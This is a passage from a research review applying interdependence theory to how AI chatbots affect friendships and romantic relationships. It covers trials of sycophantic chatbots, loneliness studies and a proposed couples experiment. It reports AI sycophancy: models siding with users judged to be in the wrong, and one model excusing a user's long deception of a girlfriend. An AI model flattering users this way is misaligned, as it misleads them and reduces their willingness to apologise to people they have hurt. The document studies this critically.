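Lower satisfaction could mean that people's comparison level rose or that their outcomes got worse. If someone expects outcomes of 4 from their friends and gets 6, satisfaction falls from 2 to 1.8 whether expectations rise to 4.2 or outcomes fall to 5.8.

People in the sycophantic group were less satisfied, though they spent as much time with others and felt about as well understood by them. The null results for time and feeling understood suggest that they had probably come to expect more from other people, rather than that they were getting less.

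That argument holds only if outcomes stayed the same, which the data can't establish. The estimated difference in feeling understood by others was −0.08 standard deviations, but with groups of this size the true difference could plausibly be as large as −0.23, which is larger than the difference in satisfaction.

People's interactions with others may also have worsened in ways the trial did not measure. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot gave more self-focused and less prosocial advice than the other two, and its users reported stronger intentions to act on it. Someone who follows such advice may have more tense conversations, and would then be less satisfied without having raised their standards. But when the researchers tested one version of this idea in an additional experiment, a single sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more.

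The trial showed an effect of the chatbot, but it did not directly measure whether people's standards rose. That would have required asking them before and after the three weeks what they expected from a friend or partner. Interviews with users of AI companions come closer to this. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), a study of Chinese women who used an AI boyfriend on the app Soul, describes an "ideal partner effect", in which the AI's constant attentiveness raised what some women wanted from a partner. Some of the young adults interviewed by Chen and Hiniker also judged people against their AI companions. Neither set of interviews had a comparison group, so they don't show that the chatbots caused the higher standards. The Chinese women also lowered their expectations of the AI when it forgot things or gave scripted replies.

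Even if the comparison level did rise, the trial doesn't show that people became less committed to anyone. Its questions were about social interactions in general, and it did not measure commitment, accommodation or sacrifice. Rusbult's 1980 version of the model would not predict a fall in commitment.

The general question may also help explain why this result differs from the Brigham Young survey, in which frequent users of AI companions were more satisfied with their human partners than other people were. A chatbot could make people a little less satisfied with friends and relatives but barely change how they feel about a spouse. The simpler explanation is that the people in the survey had chosen to use AI companions.

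### From an advice chatbot to an AI companion

The participants in the trial were paid to discuss set topics with a chatbot that kept no memory of earlier conversations, and they were not looking for a companion. Someone with a Replika partner may talk to it for hours a day and have years of shared history with it, which could make the effect much larger. But such a user may also be less inclined to hold friends to a machine's standard.

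Affirmation probably mattered more in these conversations than it does in everyday chat about, say, a film, because people discussed personal dilemmas. In a dilemma, they may well be partly wrong, and a good friend might tell them so.

Three weeks is also too short to show the long-term effects. The change in participants' preferred source of advice appeared early and then persisted, which suggests that it may level off. But participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot through the end of the experiment, so other effects could grow.

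The changes in the main outcomes were no greater among people with weaker social networks or people who already trusted AI advice. Satisfaction was not one of the main outcomes, so affirmation's effect on it could still depend on how many friends a person has.

### Choosing among the three chatbots

The researchers assigned people to a chatbot in the trial, but users can often choose or adjust their own. To find out what people prefer, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to all three chatbots, labelled only as models A, B and C, and then pick the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected from an even split.

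People who picked the affirming chatbot were more likely to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who picked the challenging one to say it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot more often said its advice was the most objective. Some people therefore want a chatbot to question them, at least about a personal problem, and a company that offered one would have customers. But Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that giving users a choice of styles is unlikely to reduce sycophancy much, because so many choose the affirming chatbot.

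The experiment may overstate how much people want unconditional agreement. Each conversation lasted only three turns, which is too short for agreement to become tiresome. People also had no option that was both warm and honest. The researchers had removed affirming language from the neutral chatbot, so anyone who wanted a little encouragement had to choose the sycophantic one.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested a wider range of replies, from critical to extremely sycophantic. People generally found affirming but balanced replies warmest, and more flattering ones less warm. But when the topic was conflict in personal relationships, the most sycophantic replies seemed warmer again. People may be most receptive to excessive agreement when they have just quarrelled with someone.

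## Experiments on apologising and making repairs after conflict

If people are especially receptive to a chatbot's agreement just after a quarrel, the other person may be worse off. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how an approving chatbot affects people's willingness to apologise and put things right. Their experiments come closer than any others to measuring accommodation after contact with AI.

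These experiments don't match accommodation exactly, because accommodation is a response to a partner's bad behaviour, and Cheng and colleagues asked about conflicts in which the participants may have behaved badly themselves. But in many quarrels both people have behaved badly, and whoever apologises first has to overlook the other's part in it. Rusbult and colleagues also count changing oneself as a form of voice, the active and constructive response to a problem, and the new experiments included a question about changing oneself.

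### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 language models with people, using 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. Among the human answers that took a clear position, 39% endorsed what the advice-seeker had done or planned to do. The models' rate was 48% higher. This appears to mean 48 percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. Most of the models' replies took no clear position, so the typical model's figure is based on 885 replies.

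The second comparison used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the poster was 0% by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. According to a preprint of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models had to answer with a bare verdict, so the 51% describes their judgements rather than the advice they would normally write.

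Approval can be harder to recognise in AI models' ordinary advice. In an example from Stanford (2026), a user asked whether they had been wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model called this unconventional but attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected in a letter to *Science*, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), that highly rated comments from strangers may not represent everyday life, where people also flatter each other. Cheng and colleagues replied that no single human baseline is right, because people use a chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant at once. They left open whether people close to the advice-seeker would agree more or less than strangers do. For interdependence theory, the comparison with close others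 is more relevant, because the alternative to a chatbot is usually a friend or partner, and a friend who hears only one side of a story may well agree with it. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may differ.

### Approval against disapproval

In the first two experiments, American adults imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum, which involved relatives, a shared home, parenting or social expectations. In each conflict, Reddit users had judged the person whose role the participant took to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had disagreed. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict.

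The third experiment used real conflicts. Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people and screened out 881, keeping those who remembered a conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. The conflict might have been with a friend or an ex, according to Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026). The final 800 participants discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers told the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for half of the participants, and as the opposite for the other half. In examples shown by The Decoder, the approving version praised a user's decision not to invite a sister, while the disapproving version called leaving out a brother unjustified and asked the user to consider his point of view.

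Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated three statements about repair: that they should apologise, that they should do something to make things better, and that they should change certain aspects of themselves so that it wouldn't happen again. The table compares people who got approval with those who got disapproval, and the percentages are relative to the disapproval group's average.

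| Experiment | Participants | How right they felt | Willingness to make repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply said to be from a person or an AI | 801 | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

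The 10% in the last row is how much lower average willingness to make repairs was, not the share of people who refused to apologise. Willingness averaged about 4.4 among participants who had talked to the approving chatbot and 4.9 among those who had talked to the disapproving one, as if half of the first group had each marked one point lower. Judging by the margin of error, the difference is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen person from the second group would be more willing than one from the first about 57% of the time.

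The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had their own view of what had happened. Nobody had judged who was at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and the disapproving chatbot would have criticised them anyway. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can change people's willingness to apologise, but not how often the approving chatbot talked them out of an apology they owed.

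Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make repairs, even though participants trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it. Another person who said the same things might therefore do as much damage as a chatbot. But people who thought their adviser was objective were more strongly affected, and participants in the live chats described the approving chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. Most people know that their best friend is on their side, and they may not discount a chatbot's approval in the same way.

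The largest limitation is that Cheng and colleagues included neither a neutral chatbot nor a group that had no conversation. The half-point gap could come entirely from approval making people less willing to apologise, if they would have rated their willingness at 4.9 without any conversation, or entirely from disapproval making them more willing, if they would have rated it at 4.4. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as tacit approval. They did check that their approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did, so the half point is a reasonable estimate of the gap between a typical chatbot of the time and one that tells users they were wrong.

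### A different reading of the same quarrel

Approval seems to work by changing how people understand the conflict. Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or address that person's point of view. Someone who hears only about their own good intentions has less reason to think anyone else was hurt.

In a footnote to their 1991 paper, Rusbult and colleagues suggested that accommodation depends partly on attributions, meaning people's explanations of why a partner behaved badly. People should be more likely to accommodate if they think a hurtful remark was unintended or that the partner had a right to be irritated, for example after weeks of neglect. A chatbot could supply or withhold such explanations.

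The example of John and Mary shows how this could change behaviour. With a weight of 0.5 on Mary's outcomes, John answered her rude remark constructively because that was worth 3 to him and retaliating was worth 2. Suppose he first describes the remark to a chatbot, which tells him that anyone would find it insulting. Letting it pass now hurts his pride more, so a constructive reply leaves him with −1 instead of 1. With Mary's outcome included, that reply is worth −1 + (0.5 × 4) = 1, which is less than the 2 from retaliating. He therefore retaliates, even though he cares about Mary as much as he did before.

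In the alternatives prediction, by contrast, John retaliates because he needs Mary less and gives her outcomes less weight. Cheng and colleagues did not measure commitment, and eight rounds of conversation about one incident are unlikely to have changed it much. Their results support the claim that AI can reduce accommodation, but not the alternatives prediction. People rated themselves 13% more likely to return to the approving chatbot with similar questions, which could eventually make it a better alternative to a friend for advice. But willingness to apologise dropped immediately, before people could form a habit of returning.

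PsyPost's *New study highlights the importance of perspective taking* describes research linking how people recall past conflicts with a partner to how they behave in disagreements. People who explained the conflicts angrily were more verbally aggressive, and those who took their partner's perspective were less so. For example, one person might call a partner selfish for arriving late to an anniversary dinner, while another might remember that the partner was stressed by internship interviews. These are associations, and people with aggressive partners may have good reason to recall their quarrels angrily.

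The experiments show directly that approval makes people feel more in the right, but not that this feeling, or the neglect of the other person's perspective, made them less willing to apologise. The disapproving chatbot was told to find fault with the user, so it was bound to talk more about whoever the user had hurt.

### A study that found no effect on blame

In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, the sycophantic group had lower social satisfaction. A similar possible explanation is that conversations about conflicts had lowered these participants' opinion of the other people involved. The researchers tested this in an additional preregistered study of 1,099 people, which compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in conflict scenarios. After a single conversation, users of the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than users of the neutral one did, and they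 were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

Cheng and Lee co-authored both papers, so the disagreement can't be explained by rival laboratories. Sample size probably doesn't explain it either, because a study with two groups of about 550 has a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect on repair in the live chats was larger than that.

The comparison conditions are a better explanation. Suppose that willingness to make repairs averages 4.4 after approval, 4.5 after a neutral conversation and 4.9 after disapproval. Approval would then differ from disapproval by 0.5 but from neutrality by only 0.1, which a study of this size would probably miss. Certainty followed a similar pattern in the three-week trial.

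There are two ways to interpret such a pattern. Disapproval may change people's minds, while approval leaves them roughly where they started. Or people may take a neutral response as approval too, because when they describe what they did and hear no objection, they assume there is none. Ibrahim and colleagues removed validating language from their neutral chatbot, but removing validation doesn't add an objection. If the second interpretation is right, a chatbot would have to bring up the other person's side, and not merely stop flattering people, to make them readier to apologise.

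The studies also measured different outcomes, as Cheng and colleagues asked people about their own conduct and Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the other person's. Someone who left a sister off a guest list can feel more justified without thinking the sister did anything wrong. They can also understand why she is upset and still believe they owe her no apology. So a chatbot could reduce apologies without increasing blame of the other person.

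The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but the null result weakens the case for the mechanism Cheng and colleagues proposed, in which affirmation makes people lose sight of the other person's perspective. It also leaves no good evidence that an approving chatbot makes people less willing to apologise than if they had talked to nobody.

### From intentions to conduct

Participants rated whether they should apologise, but people often fail to do what they think they should. The conflicts in the live chats were also in the past, and some may have ended long before. Someone who has already made up with a friend might reasonably see no need to do more.

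The letters people wrote to the other person are the closest these experiments come to measuring behaviour. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of those who got disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got approval. This analysis was exploratory, but the gap is large, and writing an apology takes more effort than ticking a box. The paper describes the writing task for the imagined conflicts, and Michigan Public reports that people in the live chats wrote letters too. An apology to an imaginary flatmate is easy to make because nobody will read it and raise old grievances.

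There is some reason to take such answers seriously, because in earlier studies of couples, Rusbult and colleagues found that people who described themselves as accommodating generally behaved that way in the laboratory. But those people were describing habits formed over months with one partner. An opinion formed in a few minutes with a chatbot may not last until the next conversation with the person concerned.

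In real life, that person also gets to reply. A friend who says "you really hurt me" gives the user information that the chatbot left out, which might quickly undo the chatbot's effect. But the two of them have to talk first, and a user who feels entirely in the right may not start the conversation. Real users can also go back to the chatbot after every round of a quarrel. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researcher Dana Calacci says that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model. The experiments didn't test the effect of the friend's reply or of repeated conversations with the chatbot, so their half-point effect could overstate or understate how much people's behaviour changes.

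### Is friction good for people?

*Science* published Anat Perry's commentary *In defense of social friction* (2026) alongside the experiments. Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that people need the discomfort of dealing with others who disagree with them. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," she told *Scientific American*. People who instead get distorted feedback become less able to handle the real social world. Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht's *Against Frictionless AI* (2026) extends the argument to work, where the effort that AI removes may also help people grow.

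Perry argues that people learn they have behaved badly when others object. The experiments support this, because people who heard objections were more willing to apologise. But the objections came from a chatbot, so people can apparently learn this without a confrontation with another person. Perry also argues that dealing with friction builds a skill, which is close to the ability prediction. An experiment with a single eight-round conversation can't test that, because it is too short for anyone to lose a social skill.

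The best reply is that some friction only hurts people and teaches them nothing. *Friction is Infrastructure* (Michael, 2026), a newsletter post written by an AI agent, quotes an essay published under an AI companion's name. The essay suggests that the friction people defend may be "just toxicity with a better publicist", and it separates disagreement, boundaries and making up after a quarrel from silent treatment, scorekeeping and manipulation. This is an odd source, but couples research supports the distinction. Rusbult and colleagues cite several studies in which unhappy couples were more likely than happy ones to answer hostility with hostility. The unhappy couples had plenty of friction, but it doesn't seem to have taught them to get on.

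A supportive listener might help by calming someone down before they reply. Time to think helps people respond constructively, and ten minutes of complaining to a chatbot at least provides that time. The person whose partner was late for dinner might use it to get over the first anger and remember the interviews. When someone's partner regularly mistreats them, it may be accurate to tell them that they are not to blame, and an apology from them could make matters worse.

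It is less clear whether a chatbot can be supportive without being sycophantic. In a letter quoted by Simanaitis, Meng warns that reducing sycophancy could also make chatbots seem less empathetic. Cheng and colleagues answered that a warm, friendly style did not account for their effects, which suggests that the harm comes from endorsing what the user did. But the warm replies in their experiment differed from the others mainly in tone, with phrases such as "I'm here for you". A good friend often also says that the hurt makes sense, while reserving judgement on what the person did about it. The experiments did not test that kind of support, so they can't show whether it makes people more or less willing to apologise.

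## Studies of loneliness and time spent with other people

Someone may talk to a chatbot about a quarrel instead of phoning a friend. According to the investment prediction, that could weaken the friendship. The main studies of loneliness among AI users measured how lonely people felt, how much time they spent with others, or how much they told a chatbot, but not investments in Rusbult's sense.

Loneliness is the least direct of these measures. Psychologists define it as the gap between the social connection people want and what they have, so it resembles dissatisfaction more than a lack of investment. Suppose a woman wants five evenings of company a week and spends three with friends. If a chatbot feels as good as company on the other two, she stops being lonely without seeing her friends less. If she then spends two of her three evenings with friends on the chatbot instead, she still isn't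 lonely, but she is investing less time in her friendships. Loneliness can also rise without any loss of investment if people come to want more from the same friends.

### Relief after fifteen minutes

The best evidence that AI companions ease loneliness comes from the experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, people rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after spending 15 minutes on one of several activities.

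| Activity | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting online with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with the same AI, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI reduced loneliness about as much as a person did, but the person was a stranger from the same online panel. The groups were small, partly because about half of the 601 recruits failed a comprehension check and the researchers excluded them. The results were similar when the researchers included those who had failed the question that caused most of the confusion.

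In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes every day for a week, while 362 others only reported each day how lonely they felt. Loneliness in the chatbot group averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it, but the relief seems to have worn off by the next day. The comparison group averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the three days for which the paper gives figures, so people with a chatbot were about as lonely before their sessions as people without one. The benefit also didn't grow over the week. Hermann, a marketing professor who did not take part in the research, calls the effect "momentary relief" in an article by Schoenberger.

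De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on the same model. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant. It didn't change with a chatbot that only did arithmetic, grammar and unit conversion. The study also measured how heard people felt, meaning how much they sensed that the chatbot had listened with attention, empathy and respect. This accounted for more of the differences in loneliness than how competent they thought the chatbot was.

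These experiments show that a chatbot can meet a need that friends also meet, but the researchers didn't ask whether people saw less of their friends. Feeling less lonely could lead people to see their friends less or more. Loneliness pushes people to look for company, as De Freitas and colleagues note, so someone who feels better after 15 minutes with a chatbot may not bother to phone anyone. But feeling less miserable may also make that person better company and more willing to go out.

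One longer study supports the second possibility. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes two groups who were equally lonely at the start. The group that talked to Replika was less lonely than the other after one, three and five months, and also less socially anxious. Its members had become more confident with people, which could help them invest in friendships.

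### A chatbot or another first-year student

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, tested whether relief builds up over a longer time. For two weeks, 296 first-semester university students texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers designed Sam to give steady support based on findings about good relationships. Li told Crisis Now that Sam also had to use emojis and chat like a first-year student. The human partners had no training in giving support.

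Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and by about 2% among those who used a chatbot or wrote in a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. UBC Psychology reports that only the first group became less lonely and that the chatbot worked no better than the journal.

This result is compatible with those of De Freitas and colleagues, who found the largest effects immediately after a conversation. A chatbot may make someone feel better for an evening without changing how lonely they are over two weeks. The comparison groups also differed. Writing even a sentence a day in a journal might help a little, whereas doing nothing made people lonelier.

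Of these studies, this experiment comes closest to showing what someone gives up by spending time on a chatbot instead of a person. Two students who text for a fortnight learn about each other's courses, families and worries, and they can meet afterwards. Their conversations are an investment in a possible friendship, which a student who tells Sam the same things doesn't make with anyone on campus. Li and colleagues paired the students at random, so sociable people choosing human partners can't explain the benefit.

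But the researchers also supplied the human partner. In ordinary life, a lonely student may have nobody to text, so Sam would be about as good as a diary and would take nothing away from a friendship. Students lose out only if they would otherwise have contacted someone, and the experiment doesn't show how many would have. First-year students are also at a stage when two weeks of texting can start a friendship. Someone with a settled circle of friends might lose much less by spending that time on a chatbot.

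### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

Experiments of a week or two can't show whether people gradually drift apart. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used a chatbot socially in the past four months, which included asking it for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

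People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next. People who used chatbots more also tended to feel more isolated four months later. Isolation and chatbot use may each increase the other, but the surveys can't establish this because something else, such as depression, could explain both changes. Folk and Dunn accounted for major events such as moving house or breaking up, but many troubles don't involve such an event.

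The finding that chatbot use predicted later emotional isolation also depended on the measure. Folk and Dunn assessed emotional isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer significantly predicted a loss of connection. If people were withdrawing investments from their friends, the damage should appear in the broader measure. But that measure was also more stable, so a few months may have been too short for it to change. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

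The finding that loneliness comes first is therefore the firmer of the two. It complicates the investment prediction because people who already feel cut off from others may have less human company to withdraw from. In a one-off survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but personality, social network size and problematic use did.

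### What people tell Character.AI

Disclosures also count as investments. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, from fictional heroes to romantic partners. Of those surveyed, 237 also shared their chats, which contained 464,687 messages.

Only 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, though 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "companion". That 12% scored about half a point lower on a seven-point scale of well-being than other users who were equally involved with the app. Within this group, well-being was about 0.3 points lower for each standard deviation increase in willingness to disclose personal matters to a chatbot. Among the other users, greater willingness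 to disclose went with very slightly higher well-being.

This pattern is surprising because people who confide in each other usually do better. According to Stanford University (2026), the researchers suspect that chatbots can't confide in return and may respond badly to emotional conversations. But distress could explain both the disclosure and the low well-being, since people in trouble have more to disclose. In the donated chats, 61% of highly personal conversations involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. The result is also uncertain because the 12% amount to only about 130 people, and the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers instead identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbot.

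Zhang and colleagues asked users how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters. Those with fewer confidants disclosed more to chatbots, perhaps because they had nobody else to tell. But a person who takes every worry to a chatbot for a year might also end up with fewer confidants. A single survey can't show which came first, so it leaves open whether users would otherwise have told these things to a person.

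About 60% of the users had a romantic partner. After the researchers adjusted for the number of confidants and other characteristics, users with partners were about five percentage points more likely than single users to be using AI mainly for companionship. These users had someone at home to confide in, but the survey didn't cover what they told their partners.

#### A follow-up one year later

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about 12 months apart. The first survey had 1,182 respondents, probably including most of those in the earlier study. Of these, 439 answered the second survey, and 108 of them had stopped using chatbots by then.

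In their second survey, Zhang and colleagues asked how much time people had spent with others in person each day over the past week. Users who were more involved with chatbots had spent less, with a coefficient of −0.17, where 0 means no association. Using chatbots for companionship and disclosing more to them had similar associations (−0.14 and −0.15). People who spent less time with others also had lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as evidence that chatbots displace human company and that losing it makes people worse off.

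Only the second survey included a question about time spent with other people, so the data show how each person's chatbot use changed over the year but not how their social life changed. Someone who spent an hour a day with others in 2026 may have spent just as little time with them in 2025, before turning to a chatbot. The data therefore fit the investment prediction and the finding that isolated people turn to chatbots equally well.

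Time with people also explains less of the link between chatbot use and lower well-being than the paper's summary suggests. Zhang and colleagues write that it mainly explained the link, but in their figures it accounts for about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being, while 0.05 or 0.06 remain unexplained. Less time with people might therefore account for between a quarter and a third of a small association, although the unexplained part was not statistically significant.

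Studies of individual users tend to miss the effects on the people around them. If a man spends his evenings with a chatbot, his wife and friends lose his company whether or not he feels any worse. Interdependence theory would describe this as a fall in his wife's outcomes from the marriage, which makes her less satisfied with it and less dependent on it. Her commitment could weaken even if she has never used the chatbot.

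### Two weeks without AI assistants

Only an experiment can show whether AI use reduces time with people, and the first trials to test this found no such effect. In the three-week trial of affirming chatbots, people spent as much time with others whichever chatbot they used. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same over four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, with 981 participants who were apparently the same people Shi and colleagues analysed. Those assigned to discuss personal matters with ChatGPT were no lonelier, and socialised no less, than those who discussed impersonal ones. By the end, more of them said they would choose to confide in an AI, but this preference hadn't reduced their contact with other people.

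These results count against the investment prediction, at least over a few weeks. But both trials compared one kind of chatbot conversation with another. If regular AI use of any kind reduces people's contact with each other, it would do so in every group, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 625 participants, all Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, were assigned between May and July 2026. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. The table compares the changes in the two groups, in standard deviations.

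| Outcome | Two weeks compared with one day | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | 0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of contact in person | 0.18 | Yes |
| Number of people dealt with each day | 0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising each day | 0.13 | No |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break ended | −0.16 | Yes |

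A difference of 0.10 standard deviations is small. A randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53% of the time. The effect on time spent socialising is less certain than the effect on the number of people. The difference in time was not statistically significant when averaged over the fortnight, though its growth over that period was.

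#### Fewer reasons to ask for help

This experiment is the strongest evidence that AI use reduces human contact, but it isn't evidence about AI companions. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. A fifth of participants said they had never used AI socially. Most participants did not give up a confidant for the two weeks, so the experiment can't show that a chatbot had been competing with their friends for affection.

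They may instead have regained reasons to talk to people. Suppose a man wants to know how to fix a leaking tap. If he phones his sister, he gets an answer and also hears about her week. If he asks ChatGPT, he gets the answer sooner but doesn't call her. He then loses a chance to talk to her and be helped by her, even though he isn't using ChatGPT for company. Small favours can build trust too. They are much weaker evidence of care than large sacrifices, but they come up far more often.

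The explanation based on asking people for help is plausible, but few participants gave it. When asked how their social lives had changed, 8% of those in the two-week group mentioned turning to people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues. More of them, 19%, described wanting more contact, such as staying longer in conversations or getting in touch with people. Others mentioned having more free time or being more attentive. About 42% noticed little or no change, and 9% said that their social lives had got worse or that the effect was mixed.

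People who spent the most time on AI each day didn't gain the most from giving it up, which suggests that AI doesn't simply use up hours that would have gone to friends. The effect on loneliness was instead larger among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. Someone who has asked ChatGPT about every small problem since 2023 may no longer think of asking a neighbour, even if each question takes only a minute.

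This finding fits interdependence theory's prediction about alternatives at least as well as its prediction about investment. When people judge their alternatives need by need, a good AI assistant makes them less dependent on others for information and advice, and a companion chatbot makes them less dependent on others for feeling heard. Either could then reduce investment, because people who need each other less have fewer reasons to spend time together. Practical AI may also mostly replace contact with colleagues, neighbours and relatives, so a marriage might be unaffected. The researchers counted people and hours but did not ask whom participants saw, what they told each other, or how committed they were.

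#### How far to trust the result

The participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have made a special effort to see people because they had been asked to reflect on their social lives. Giving the comparison group a one-day break reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. More people also dropped out of the comparison group (26% against 14%), perhaps because they earned under $6 for their break and the other group earned $80. The researchers corrected for the difference in dropout as far as they could. The extra money seems unlikely to explain the results, since the two groups' moods didn't differ. The study also left out anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, and these may be the people who rely on it most.

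The two-week group was still less lonely two weeks after everyone could use AI again, which is the most interesting result for a theory about investment. People may have kept up contacts they renewed during the break. For example, a sister who explained how to fix a tap might call the following week to ask whether it worked. But the two-week group also reported using AI less than the others, although usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered this last survey, which didn't ask how much time they spent with other people.

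## A study design that would test the predictions

No trial of AI chatbots so far has measured how committed people were to a partner or compared a companion that asks for consideration with one that doesn't. One study could do both. It would recruit couples in which neither partner regularly uses an AI companion, give some of the couples a companion for twelve weeks, and keep following both partners for three months after access ends.

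### Three groups of couples

Researchers would randomly pick one partner in each couple to be the user, then randomly assign the couple to one of three groups. In the first group, the user would get an undemanding companion that is warm, patient and agreeable. In the second, the user would get an equally warm companion that sometimes disagrees, declines a request or asks for consideration. Couples in the third group would get no companion but would fill in the same questionnaires and diaries as the others.

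Suppose that after twelve weeks, users of the undemanding companion are 0.3 points less committed to their partners than people without a companion. The lack of demands could be the reason, but so could the companion's warmth or the time people spent on it. The demanding companion helps separate these explanations. If its users are also 0.3 points less committed, the lack of demands made no difference. If they are only 0.1 points less committed, the lack of demands accounts for the other 0.2.

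The group without a companion would show whether both companions weaken commitment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that two of the strongest studies of whether AI replaces human company, a four-week trial and a year-long panel, lacked a comparison without AI.

The demanding companion might ask to finish a story before the user changes the subject, or refuse to help write a spiteful message. Because accommodation is a response to bad behaviour, the companion should also be curt now and then, and warm up again only if the user responds well. People may then find it colder overall, so warmth could again explain any difference in the results. Researchers could correct for this by adjusting the model's internal activity, as Kirk and colleagues did, until people in a pilot study rated the two companions equally warm. Sessions should be the same length, say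 20 minutes, since people might otherwise spend less time with the demanding companion.

*Filter Babel* (2026) questions whether designed friction can substitute for another person's will, which can have "independent material effects on you". An AI companion can at most end the session. If the demanding companion were no better for relationships than the undemanding one, the reason might be that its demands poorly imitated a person's.

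### Questionnaires, diaries and a raffle

Most of the measures already exist. *The Investment Model Scale* (Rusbult, Martz and Agnew, 1998) lists 37 statements about a relationship, and Rusbult, Verette and colleagues (1991) used 24 items on accommodation. The diary question in the table is a new example.

| What it measures | Sample item or task | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "Our relationship makes me very happy" | Both partners |
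| Alternatives | "My alternatives are attractive to me" | Both partners |
| Investments | "I have told my partner many private things about myself" | Both partners |
| Commitment | "I am committed to maintaining my relationship with my partner" | Both partners |
| Comparison level | "Would you say that you expect a lot out of your romantic relationships?" | User |
| Accommodation | How often, when the partner yells, "I sulk and try to avoid my partner for awhile" | User, with a matching version for the partner |
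| Willingness to sacrifice | "To what extent would you consider giving up Activity 1?" | User, with the partner's estimate |
| Actual sacrifice | Entering oneself or one's partner in a raffle | User |
| Daily behaviour | Whom did you tell first about the worst part of your day? | Both partners |

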